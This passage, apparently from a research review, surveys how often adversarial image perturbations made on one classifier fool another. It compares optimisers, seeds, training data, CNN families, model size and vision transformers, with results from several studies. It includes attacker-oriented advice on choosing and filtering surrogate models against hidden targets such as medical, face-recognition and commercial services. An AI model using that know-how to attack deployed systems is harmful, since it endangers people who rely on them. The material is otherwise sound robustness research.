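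*TREND* also reports that examples transfer well from SGD-trained networks to Adam-trained ones, but not the other way. Under PGD, this holds for both versions of VGG-11 but not for ResNet-18, where examples made on the Adam-trained network transfer slightly better. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the confidence parameter κ set to 30, it holds for every network and the gap is large. With ResNet-18, 88.3% of examples transferred from SGD to Adam and 14.9% from Adam to SGD.

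Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the size of the perturbations. In the tests between copies trained with the same optimiser, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed images by an average l2 distance of 0.99 on SGD-trained ResNet-18 networks and 0.27 on Adam-trained ones. If a network's scores are spread more widely, a smaller change is enough to reach the margin that κ requires. PGD used almost the same l2 distance on both, and its asymmetry was small and in the opposite direction.

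The table's 64.5% PGD transfer rate for VGG-11 covers only the images that fooled the Adam-trained source, about 2,830 on average. Carlini–Wagner fooled that source on about 8,340 images in the same comparison. If failures on the source counted as failures to transfer, the PGD rate would be about 22%, compared with 72% from SGD to Adam. The asymmetry is therefore much stronger for this network than the filtered rates show.

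An earlier result from Szegedy and colleagues shows the same effect of perturbation size in a simpler setting. They trained linear classifiers on all the MNIST training images with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The minimal changes needed to fool a classifier with a stronger penalty had a root mean square size of 0.1, against 0.062 for one with a weaker penalty. The larger changes also fooled the classifier with the weaker penalty 87.1% of the time. The smaller changes fooled the classifier with the stronger penalty 11.7% of the time, barely above the 10% of clean training images it already misclassified.

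### Predicting whether one image will transfer

The average transfer rate can be stable even when rates differ greatly between images. Katzir and Elovici trained a convolutional network on MNIST and made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images. They tried every example on 100 other networks that differed from the source network only in their starting weights. An example's expected transfer rate is the share of those 100 networks that it fooled.

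The mean transfer rate was 8%. The attack, a version of HopSkipJump with full access to the source classifier, moves along that classifier's decision boundary and produces examples very close to it, so a low rate is unsurprising. The standard deviation of the expected rate was 0.18 across all examples but averaged only 0.02 among examples made from the same image, so whether an example transferred depended mostly on which digit image it came from. A few images had expected rates of 80% or more, but most had low or negligible ones.

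With VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, the mean rose to 36%. Individual perturbations also mattered more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 within an image and 0.45 overall. In a further test, Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of examples on two source networks that differed only in their starting weights. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time, largely because many examples fooled no target, whichever source they came from. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%.

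They argue from these results that transfer is a much smaller threat than the usual averages suggest. The target's decision boundary determines whether an example works, and where training data are sparse, the boundary's position depends on the random starting weights, which the attacker cannot know. An average rate therefore doesn't tell the attacker whether a particular example will work. For someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system undetected, they say, even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable.

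An attacker who can upload many images to a website and loses nothing when one fails only needs to know the average transfer rate. If that rate is 8%, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of 30 examples made from different, randomly chosen images will work. Thirty perturbations of the same image would help far less, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

Judging by the same data, transfer also seems more predictable than Katzir and Elovici allow. If the share of networks each example fools averages 0.36, the standard deviation of those shares can't exceed 0.48. The reported standard deviation is 0.45, so close to the limit that most of the CIFAR-10 examples must have fooled either nearly all of the 100 networks or hardly any. An attacker who knew the target's architecture and training data could train a few copies, test each example on them, and keep those that fooled every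 copy. These examples would be much more likely than average to fool the target, though not certain to.

This works only if the copies resemble the target. Katzir and Elovici also tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The mean transfer rate was 74%, nine times the rate for the neural networks, but the correlation between an example's expected rates on the two kinds of target was only 0.24. An attacker would therefore have learned little from tests on neural networks about which examples would fool a forest.

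### Different patients

An outside attacker may know a medical system's architecture but have no access to its training data, since hospitals hold private collections of scans. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, simulated this situation with three public datasets: photographs of the retina, chest X-rays, and microscope images of lymph node tissue. They randomly split each training set into two equal parts, keeping each patient's images together. They trained the target model on one part and the source model on the same part, the other part, or half of the other part.

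They measured the target's AUC (area under the curve) instead of a transfer rate. With two classes, the AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Before any attack, the targets' average AUC was 0.86 for the retina, 0.75 for X-rays and 0.87 for tissue. The table shows how much the attacks lowered the AUC, so a larger number means more transfer. The figures are averages across two attacks, FGSM and PGD, with a budget of about 2.5/255, and two architectures, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. All the networks started from random weights.

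| Source network | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same patients | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Same architecture, other patients | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Same architecture, half as many other patients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Other architecture, same patients | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Other architecture, other patients | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Other architecture, half as many other patients | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

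When the source and target shared an architecture, training them on different patients removed almost 30% of the attack's effect on the retina and X-ray targets, and more than half on the tissue targets. Both training sets were random samples of the same collection, so differences in hospital, scanner or kind of patient don't explain the loss. Real private data would probably differ more from the attacker's.

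The effect of the training data depends on the architecture. For the retina, training the source on other patients reduced transfer about as much as changing its architecture, and doing both reduced it more than either alone. For X-rays and tissue, changing the architecture caused most of the drop, and changing the patients as well made little further difference. Halving the source's training data greatly weakened the attack on the retina targets but had no clear effect for tissue, perhaps because the halved set still contained over 73,000 tissue images, compared with about 19,500 for the retina.

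When Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the perturbation values among the pixels, the targets' AUC fell by at most 0.01 at this budget, so noise alone does not explain the losses in the table.

In another test, the targets were trained on only a tenth of their part of the data, and the sources on all of the other part. When all the networks started from random weights, attacks lowered the targets' AUC by no more than 0.03. This doesn't make small private datasets a good defence. The retina targets had an AUC of only 0.61 on clean images, so attacks had little performance to reduce. For the retina and X-rays, targets that started from publicly available weights were more accurate, but attacks from sources that started the same way lowered their AUC more, and far more for the retina.

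*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested networks trained on the same images after different reversible transformations, such as a shift towards the top left. FGSM examples made on a network trained on the original images fooled the others 49.53% of the time, and PGD examples fooled them 65.88% of the time.

### The same mistake or a different one

All these rates count any wrong answer by the target. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) separated cases where the target gives the same wrong label as the source from cases where it gives a different one. On Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger colour photographs in ten classes), the two models usually made the same mistake, but they sometimes made different ones at every perturbation size, even when the models were similar.

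Katzir and Elovici measured transfer between networks that differed only in their random seed. On CIFAR-10, 36% of the adversarial examples fooled the target and 23% made it give the same wrong label as the source, so nearly two-thirds of the transfers produced the same mistake. On MNIST, the figures were 8% and 2%, so only about a quarter did. Their examples lie close to the source's decision boundary, where the source gives the wrong label only a slightly higher score, so stronger attacks might produce more agreement.

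Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation for this transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Because these patterns recur across samples of the same kind of data, networks trained on separate samples tend to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that alters such a pattern can fool them all.

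To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that a ResNet-50 gave them chosen wrong labels, then trained five other architectures on the altered images with those labels. The architectures that then classified ordinary test images best were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, which suggests that they had learned the same patterns as the ResNet-50. Waseda and colleagues extend the explanation to cases where two networks misclassify the same image differently. Both networks may rely on a pattern that the perturbation has altered but connect it with different labels.

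## How often do examples transfer between different convolutional networks?

Measured transfer rates between CNNs of different designs range from under 20% to over 90%. Networks in the same family, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, share a basic design and differ mainly in depth or width. Adversarial images usually transfer more often within a family than between families, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the attack. Later work followed the pattern of two early ImageNet studies, one with five networks and one with 18. Both used much larger perturbations than are now usual, so their percentages are not directly comparable with recent ones.

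### Five networks

In 2016, Liu and colleagues downloaded five pretrained ImageNet networks: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They attacked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Their main attack used the Adam optimiser, here adjusting pixel values instead of a network's weights, to minimise

−log(1 − p_y(x′))

where p_y(x′) is the probability that the source gives the true label y for the altered image x′. The attack ran for 100 iterations with no explicit budget. The learning rate controlled the distortion, and Liu and colleagues set it high enough to give a root mean square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale.

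The transfer rates below are 100% minus the accuracy that each target kept.

| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| ResNet-101 | 81% | – | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | – | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 83% | 83% | – | 95% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 62% | 66% | 81% | – |

Examples transferred from one ResNet to another 81% of the time on average, the same rate as from VGG-16 to the ResNets, so sharing a design did not make transfer more likely. With only 100 photographs, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so many of the differences in the table may be due to chance. GoogLeNet's results differ too much from the others to be explained that way. Its examples transferred least often, and examples from each of the other networks fooled it most often.

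Some of GoogLeNet's weakness as a target comes from its sensitivity to random noise. When Liu and colleagues added random noise about as large as the adversarial perturbations, GoogLeNet misclassified 33% of the images, VGG-16 26% and the ResNets 14–22%. These error rates are well below the transfer rates but still substantial.

A single step along the gradient, scaled to the same distortion, transferred about as well as the 100 iterations, at rates of 75–93%. GoogLeNet's examples fooled the ResNets 75–83% of the time, up from 61–66% with 100 iterations, which suggests that the longer attack had overfitted to GoogLeNet.

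Examples transferred more often within a family in two of the study's other results. In one, Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate so that the root mean square change was 1.2–1.6, and transfer rates fell to between 0% and 16%. The average was 11.5% between ResNets and about 5% between a ResNet and either of the other two networks. These rates come from small counts, and examples transferred between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet about as often as between ResNets. Still, the large perturbations in the main test may have hidden a difference between families by fooling the networks nearly every time.

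Pairs of ResNets also agreed on the wrong label more often than other pairs of networks did. When an example made on VGG-16 fooled two ResNets, they gave the same wrong label 29–40% of the time, compared with 13–23% for all other pairs, including those with VGG-16 itself. Both ranges are far above what independent guesses among 999 wrong labels would produce.

### Targeted attacks and several sources

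Targeted attacks from a single source almost never transferred. With a root mean square change of about 23, the target gave the chosen label for at most 4% of the images and had it among its top five labels for at most 11%. With a change of about 31, the target still gave the chosen label for at most 5% of the images, and for none of them in three of the 20 pairs.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks together and tested the images on the fifth. For a targeted attack with chosen label y*, they minimised

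−log( ¼ · Σᵢ pᵢ(y*) )

where pᵢ(y*) is the probability that source i gives the chosen label. This raises the average probability over the four sources. The next table compares the result with the best single source for each target. The root mean square change was about 31 for all the targeted attacks. For the untargeted ones it was about 23 with one source and 17 with four.

| Target | Targeted, best single source | Targeted, four sources | Untargeted, best single source | Untargeted, four sources |
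|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% | 95% |

The single-source attacks changed the images just as much, so larger perturbations cannot explain the improvement in targeted transfer. The improvement was largest for the three ResNets, each of which was tested on images made partly on the other two. The sources for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet included no related networks. In the untargeted test, images made on four networks fooled GoogLeNet no more often than images made on VGG-16 alone, although they needed less distortion. Most of the untargeted images that Liu and colleagues submitted to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, also fooled it.

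Single-step targeted attacks still transferred poorly when the images were made using four source networks. A single step can only move the image along one line, and networks predict few different labels along it. Liu and colleagues mapped each network's predictions on a plane through one photograph, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane.

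### Eighteen networks

In 2018, Su and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, to NASNet, which was designed by an automated search. For each source network, they took the same 1,000 random validation photographs, left out those it misclassified, and tested adversarial versions of the rest on the other 17 networks. They made the adversarial images with untargeted and targeted versions of FGSM, I-FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and EAD. The input sizes below come from their published code, *Adversarial Survey*.

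| Networks | Input width and height | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 227 | 56.9% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 224 | 71.1–71.5% |
| Inception v1 (GoogLeNet) and v2 | 224 | 69.8–73.9% |
| Inception v3, v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 | 299 | 78.0–80.4% |
| ResNet-50, 101 and 152 | 299 | 75.6–77.8% |
| DenseNet-121, 161 and 169 | 224 | 74.9–77.6% |
| Three MobileNets | 224 | 41.5–70.9% |
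| NASNet | 331 | 82.7% |

In the heatmap for untargeted I-FGSM, close to 100% of examples transferred between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families. Rates from these networks to other architectures were often much lower. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could identify a hidden network's architecture by making examples on one family after another and seeing which ones fool it.

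VGG examples would be little use for that purpose, because they fooled almost every model. Examples from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best under every attack, untargeted or targeted. Su and colleagues think this may be because VGG consists of plain convolutional layers, the basis of all the later designs, but they did not test the idea. VGG-16 examples also transferred very well to Inception v2, but Inception v2 examples did much worse on VGG.

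FGSM examples transferred best overall, followed by I-FGSM, EAD and Carlini–Wagner. A larger budget raised the transfer rate for FGSM and I-FGSM, and I-FGSM examples transferred more often when made with fewer steps. The code divides the budget by the number of steps, so when steps cancel out, the image changes by less than the budget allows. Fewer steps may therefore help partly because they change the image more in total. Raising the confidence parameter κ helped EAD, but its examples still transferred far less often than those from I-FGSM.

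### How far the 2018 rates apply today

Su and colleagues used I-FGSM budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Pixel values in *Adversarial Survey* run from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of 1, so these budgets equal 25.5/255, 51/255 and 76.5/255. The smallest is more than three times the now common 8/255, and the largest is almost five times 16/255. The near-100% rates within families come from the heatmap for the largest budget.

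A white-box attack needed far less. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the smallest l-infinity change with which targeted I-FGSM fooled each network:

change = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

For AlexNet this gives about 10/255, and for NASNet about 3/255. The budget of 76.5/255 was therefore roughly eight to 27 times what the attack needed on the source model. Even so, many examples failed to transfer between families. At the two smaller budgets, examples still transferred better within families and VGG models were still strong sources, but both budgets are larger than those in use today.

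Differences in input size complicate the comparison between families. Resizing an adversarial image often made it fail, so Su and colleagues cropped the centre for targets with a smaller input and added a white border for targets with a larger one. Cropping removed 44% of the area of a ResNet image sent to a VGG network, and the border filled 44% of the picture when a VGG image was sent to a ResNet. Networks within each of the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families share an input size, so transfer within these families required neither change.

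Cropping could therefore partly explain the low transfer between families, and the white frame could cause errors that look like successful transfer from VGG. Neither can explain the difference between VGG-16 and Inception v2, because both networks take 224-pixel images.

The scoring rule also affects some rows and columns of the matrix because it keeps attacks that failed on the source in the denominator. This matters most for Carlini–Wagner and EAD with a high κ. With κ at 40, for example, targeted attacks on one MobileNet almost never succeeded, even though it was among the easiest networks to fool with a small change. Its output scores evidently don't spread widely enough to give the required margin. A source like this can have a low transfer rate because the attack produced few working examples.

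Errors on clean images have the opposite effect, because the definition of the score doesn't exclude photographs that the target already misclassified. The smallest MobileNet is right on only 41.5% of clean images, against 71.5% for VGG-16. Even if VGG-16 got every photograph right that MobileNet did, MobileNet would still misclassify about 42% of the photographs VGG-16 got right, without any attack. Su and colleagues repeated their distortion measurements on the 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the results agreed with the main ones. This supports their conclusions about white-box robustness, but the transfer rates need a separate check.

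### The family pattern in later studies

Other studies found the same pattern without such large perturbations or differences in input size. *TREND* compared nine networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: three ResNets, a wider ResNet, a DenseNet, and VGG-11 and VGG-19 with and without batch normalisation. It used PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255 and averaged the results over five random seeds. The score excludes ordinary errors, as it did in the paper's tests of random seeds.

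VGG-11 and VGG-19 had high average transfer rates as targets mainly because examples made on one often fooled the other. The ResNets were easy to fool with examples from a wider range of networks. On the CIFAR datasets, examples transferred better from VGG networks to ResNets than in the other direction. On ImageNet, all transfer rates were lower and these trends only partly held.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested two ResNets, two DenseNets and two VGGs on ImageNet. Over 90% of I-FGSM examples transferred between VGG-13 and VGG-16, both with batch normalisation, which was nearly twice the rate for attacks from any other architecture. Transfer rates also differed more by direction between families than within them.

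In the same experiment, multi-step I-FGSM transferred better than single-step FGSM for most pairs, especially similar ones. Su and colleagues, by contrast, ranked FGSM first. Extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the source network, which a similar network may share. But differences in which pairs were tested can't fully explain the disagreement, because most pairs in both studies joined networks from different families (266 of 306 in the larger study and 24 of 30 in the smaller one).

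*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites earlier evidence that attacks on similar architectures produce similar perturbations, which offers some support for the family pattern. The paper also notes that researchers are still looking for a consistent and fair way to compare transfer rates.

Transfer rates between network families at current perturbation budgets are often far below the 61–95% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2016. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that only 17.7% of I-FGSM examples transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. But a stronger attack with the same budget more than tripled that rate, so a low rate between two families may be due as much to a weak attack as to differences between the networks.

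### Whether VGG is still the best source

VGG's lead has held up less well than the family pattern. *TREND* still recommends VGG networks to attackers because their average transfer rates were consistently high across its datasets. But its score leaves out images that failed to fool the source network, which can favour VGG. In its seed tests on CIFAR-10, PGD fooled SGD-trained VGG-11 networks on about 7,040 images, while Carlini–Wagner fooled them on about 8,480. The two attacks fooled ResNet-18 networks equally often. Counting the failures would lower the PGD transfer rates from VGG-11 by about a sixth.

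In TA-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, adversarial images made on VGG-19 transferred less often on average than those made on ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-B, both with I-FGSM and with the strongest combination of attack methods. The averages include vision transformer targets, so VGG-19 might rank higher against CNNs alone. Still, VGG isn't a safe default for an attacker who doesn't know what kind of network the target is.

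Researchers still use VGG as a source. *NAT* (2025) describes an attack in which a generator network learns to disrupt individual neurons in a VGG-16. Its tests cover 41 ImageNet models: 16 convolutional networks, seven transformers and 18 that combine the two designs. The range of targets is much wider than in the early studies, but an experiment with VGG-16 as the source can't show whether another network would have worked better.

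*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares sources more broadly, grouping its results by whether the source and target are CNNs or vision transformers. It finds that the usual level of transfer varies with the architectures involved. An average over all pairs of CNNs, however, depends on how many closely related and how many dissimilar pairs the study includes.

*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* excludes sources that have the same type of architecture as the target. Its 48 networks include at least three of almost every type, among them DenseNets and MobileNets, so without this rule the best source could often have been a close relative of the target. Even with the rule, the best source for each target did far better than a random one.

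## Does the size of the source or target model matter?

Within one family of networks, small source models usually produce more transferable examples than large ones if the small models are accurate, and large target models tend to be harder to fool. There is less evidence on whether transfer improves when the two networks are close in size. Studies often do not separate these three effects, because every transfer rate depends on both a source and a target.

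A fair comparison of models tests sources against the same targets, and tests targets with examples from the same sources. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, 57.2% of I-FGSM examples transferred from ResNet-101 to ResNet-18, but only 43.4% transferred in the other direction. Against four networks from other families, however, ResNet-18 was the better source, with an average success rate of 48.7% compared with 42.9% for ResNet-101. ResNet-101 did better when the two were tested against each other because it is harder to fool. Examples made on the four other networks fooled it about 32% of the time, compared with 43% for ResNet-18.

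### Depth on MNIST

Lei Wu and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also compared four fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with zero, two, four and eight hidden layers of 500 units each. They made the adversarial images using FGSM with a budget of 40/255.

| Hidden layers in source | Target: 0 layers | Target: 2 layers | Target: 4 layers | Target: 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
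| 2 | 52.9% | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

A deeper source lowers the transfer rate in every column, by more than half from the source with no hidden layers to the one with eight. The target's depth changes the rate by less than five percentage points in every row. Having similar depths doesn't seem to help transfer, since examples made on the eight-layer network fooled the network with no hidden layers slightly more often than the one with four.

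Wu and colleagues report that all the networks classified more than 98% of test images correctly, which would rule out accuracy as the cause. That is hard to believe for the network with no hidden layers, because linear classifiers like it usually reach only about 92% on MNIST. But the trend is just as clear among the other three networks.

The attack itself may cause part of the decline. If a deep network's gradient changes sharply over a short distance, one large step along it may not fool even the source model. The transfer rates count any images that failed this way, and the matrix has no white-box results to show how many there were.

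### Larger convolutional networks

The pattern is less regular on CIFAR-10, where Wu and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 10/255. Examples made on ResNet-20 fooled a DenseNet 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for those made on ResNet-44 and 40.3% for ResNet-56. But examples made on ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than those made on ResNet-44 did. Target size also mattered more than on MNIST. Each ResNet's examples fooled the shallower of the other two more often, by three to eight percentage points.

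On ImageNet, the team plotted how often adversarial images made on many source models fooled a VGG-19 with batch normalisation. The most successful sources had both low test error and few parameters. The team left out other VGG networks because their similarity to the target would have given them an advantage.

A separate ImageNet test, the one that included ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, lets us examine whether transfer depends on how close the source and target are in size. It used 5,000 photographs that every network classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 15/255 and five attack steps. The table compares a smaller and a larger target from the same family.

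| Source | Target family | Smaller target | Larger target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 and 161 | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 and 161 | 46.9% | 43.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 and 101 | 63.8% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-18 and 101 | 56.3% | 54.6% |

The smaller source is better against the smaller target, and the larger source is better against the larger one. Switching to the larger target lowers the small sources' transfer rates by more than 13 points but the large sources' by less than four. This suggests that similar size can help, although the table has only two networks from each family. The evidence that larger targets are harder to fool is more consistent. The larger target is harder to fool in all 12 comparisons that the full matrix allows between two targets of the same family attacked from a different family, with I-FGSM and with FGSM.

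Deeper sources may do worse because their gradients are noisier, although Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. In another experiment, they compared ordinary I-FGSM with a version that averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. Each attack used 100 gradient calculations per photograph. Against DenseNet-121, VGG-13 and VGG-19, ordinary I-FGSM transferred 51.5% of the time on average from ResNet-34 and 47.7% from ResNet-152. With averaging, which should reduce such noise, the rates were 75.2% and 75.0%, so the smaller network's lead almost disappeared. Source size may therefore matter less for attacks that use input augmentation.

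The VGG networks didn't follow the pattern. VGG-19 was a better source than VGG-13 against all three targets from other families, with and without averaging.

### Complexity without a change in size

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, also recommend simple source models, but they define complexity differently, as a model's capacity to fit its training data. They controlled it mostly through regularisation, which penalises large weights or otherwise keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely.

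Their image experiments used MNIST's eights and nines. Separate sets of 5,900 digits served to train the sources and the targets, and another 1,000 served for the attacks. The team trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of each kind of classifier:

- linear SVMs, with the regularisation constant C at 100 or 0.01 (a lower C means stronger regularisation);
- SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, with C at 100 or 1;
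- logistic regression, with C at 10 or 1;
- ridge classifiers, which fit the labels by least squares with a penalty on the weights, with that penalty at 1 or 10;
- neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, with weight decay at 0 or 0.01.

Random forests served only as targets, because they have no gradient to use in an attack. The two neural networks had the same number of parameters, so any difference between them came from regularisation, not size.

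With an l2 attack budget of 1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the low-complexity source had the higher average transfer rate for all five kinds of classifier (p < 0.01 each time). The test counted which version transferred better in each of ten repetitions, so p-values this low mean that the low-complexity source did better in all ten, but they don't show by how much. Low-complexity sources also kept most of their effectiveness when trained on a fifth of their data. The same advantage appeared in tests on Android malware, which used software features instead of images.

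Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with linear classifiers, but their more strongly regularised source also produced larger perturbations. Demontis and colleagues set the same limit on perturbation size for the more and less regularised sources.

They explain the results with a linear approximation. For an l2 budget ε, a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by about

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · R

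where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and R is the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the source's. When the two gradients point the same way, R is 1 and the attack works as well as a white-box one. The size of the target's gradient sets how vulnerable it is, whichever source the attacker uses. The source matters through R.

A third factor, which is not in the formula, is how much the source's loss at a given point changes when the source is trained on a different sample of the same data. The loss varies more for complex classifiers, so an attack may reach a maximum that exists only in one trained copy. In the MNIST tests, the sources with the most variable losses had the lowest average transfer rates.

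The approximation also predicts that complex targets are easier to fool, because weak regularisation leaves them with larger gradients. White-box tests confirmed this for all five kinds of classifier. This need not contradict the ImageNet results, where larger targets were harder to fool, because a ResNet-101 isn't simply a less regularised ResNet-18 and can have more parameters without having larger gradients. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms.

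### Is there a best size?

A source model can be too small for its adversarial examples to transfer well. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, LeNet, an early convolutional network, classified only 76.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its FGSM examples fooled ResNet-20 29.0% of the time and the DenseNet 28.7% of the time. ResNet-20's examples fooled the DenseNet more than twice as often. LeNet presumably learned a decision boundary too different from those of the accurate networks.

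Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* that the best source has an intermediate depth. Against a VGG-16, ResNet-34 was a better source than either ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.035. They also point out that on their task, which had ten ImageNet classes, a two-layer network like the largest source Demontis and colleagues used reached only about 15% accuracy.

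In attacks on four commercial image-recognition services, examples made on a VGG-16 succeeded 7.8 percentage points more often than those made on a VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. Greater depth should have helped VGG-13 and VGG-19 too, and with only one pretrained network at each depth, the result could just as well be a peculiarity of that VGG-16. Among ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, average success against the same services differed by only about 0.2 points. On a simpler task, classifying faces by gender, examples made on ResNet-50 succeeded about two points less often than those made on ResNet-18.

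*Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. Source networks with one layer fitted the data poorly, and their adversarial examples rarely transferred. Transfer was higher in deeper networks but gradually declined as more layers were added, up to five. The networks were small, so the result may not extend to modern image classifiers.

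### Vision transformers

Vision transformers stack attention blocks, and larger versions usually have more and wider blocks. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested three sizes of the standard ViT and two of T2T-ViT, a variant that merges neighbouring image patches in steps before the attention blocks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly.

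| Model | Attention blocks | Parameters | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 8 | 49 million | 77.9% |
| ViT-B | 12 | 87 million | 81.8% |
| ViT-L | 24 | 304 million | 83.1% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 14 | 22 million | 81.7% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 24 | 64 million | 82.6% |

With FGSM, transfer within a family fell as the models grew. Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that adding attention blocks makes a target model more resistant to transferred attacks, though not to white-box ones. Elsewhere they say that transfer is lower between large and small variants, in either direction, so the difference in size may matter rather than the size of the target. These explanations are hard to tell apart with two or three models per family. For example, ViT-L is both the largest of the standard ViTs and the furthest in size from the other two.

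ViT-L has wider blocks than ViT-B as well as more of them, and accuracy also rises with size in both families. But the three standard ViTs shared the same pretraining data.

### What changes along with size

A network's size can mean its number of parameters or its depth, and the two can rank networks differently. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters in 16 layers, while DenseNet-121 has 8.2 million in 121 layers. In the study by Su and colleagues, VGG networks were the strongest sources and also had the most parameters of the 18 networks, which counts against the claim that small sources are best if size is measured by parameters.

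Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size, but they based this on white-box robustness rather than transfer rates. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but the line Su and colleagues fitted to their results implies that an image must be changed about twice as much to fool AlexNet. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks needed slightly larger changes, which fits the finding that larger targets are somewhat harder to fool.

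Accuracy is the most obvious confounder, because larger networks in a family are usually more accurate. Using only photographs that every network classifies correctly excludes ordinary errors, but a more accurate network may still classify those photographs with a wider margin. A larger target could then be harder to fool because it has learned the task better rather than because it has more parameters.

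Models of different sizes can also differ in their training data. The standard ViTs that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, while their convolutional networks were trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. A comparison of the 304-million-parameter ViT-L with their 23-million-parameter ResNet-50 therefore reflects differences in design and training data as well as size.

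Larger models often take larger images. One ViT hybrid in the same study used images 384 pixels wide. Such an image has almost three times as many pixels as one 224 pixels wide, so an attack that changes every pixel by the full l-infinity budget produces an l2 change about 1.7 times as large. Different input sizes also cause the resizing and cropping problems that Su and colleagues faced. Aldahdooh and colleagues left the hybrid out of several of their white-box comparisons because of its image size.

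The length of training matters too. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) stopped training its source models early and beat the best earlier attack by seven to ten percentage points. ResNet-18 was the strongest source it tested. A small and a large network trained for the same number of passes through the data may not be equally close to this favourable early stage. The choice of optimiser may also confound comparisons of model size, since it strongly affected transfer between copies of one network in *TREND*.

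Recent studies have not separated the effect of size from other factors. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), one attack transferred better from ResNet-18 than from ResNet-101 to at least seven of 11 targets, including ResNet-50 and Swin, a vision transformer. This supports the case for small sources, but the comparison covers only two sizes from one family. *Defense That Attacks* covers more families, but it uses only small sources and mostly large targets. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary size alone at scale, with the same training data, image size and accuracy for every network and several random seeds at each size.

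## Is transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers lopsided?

On ImageNet, adversarial images made on a vision transformer usually fool convolutional networks more often than the reverse, typically by 10 to 25 percentage points. But the gap depends on the networks' training and input size as well as their architecture, and it was reversed in one set of CIFAR-100 experiments.

### Three transfer matrices

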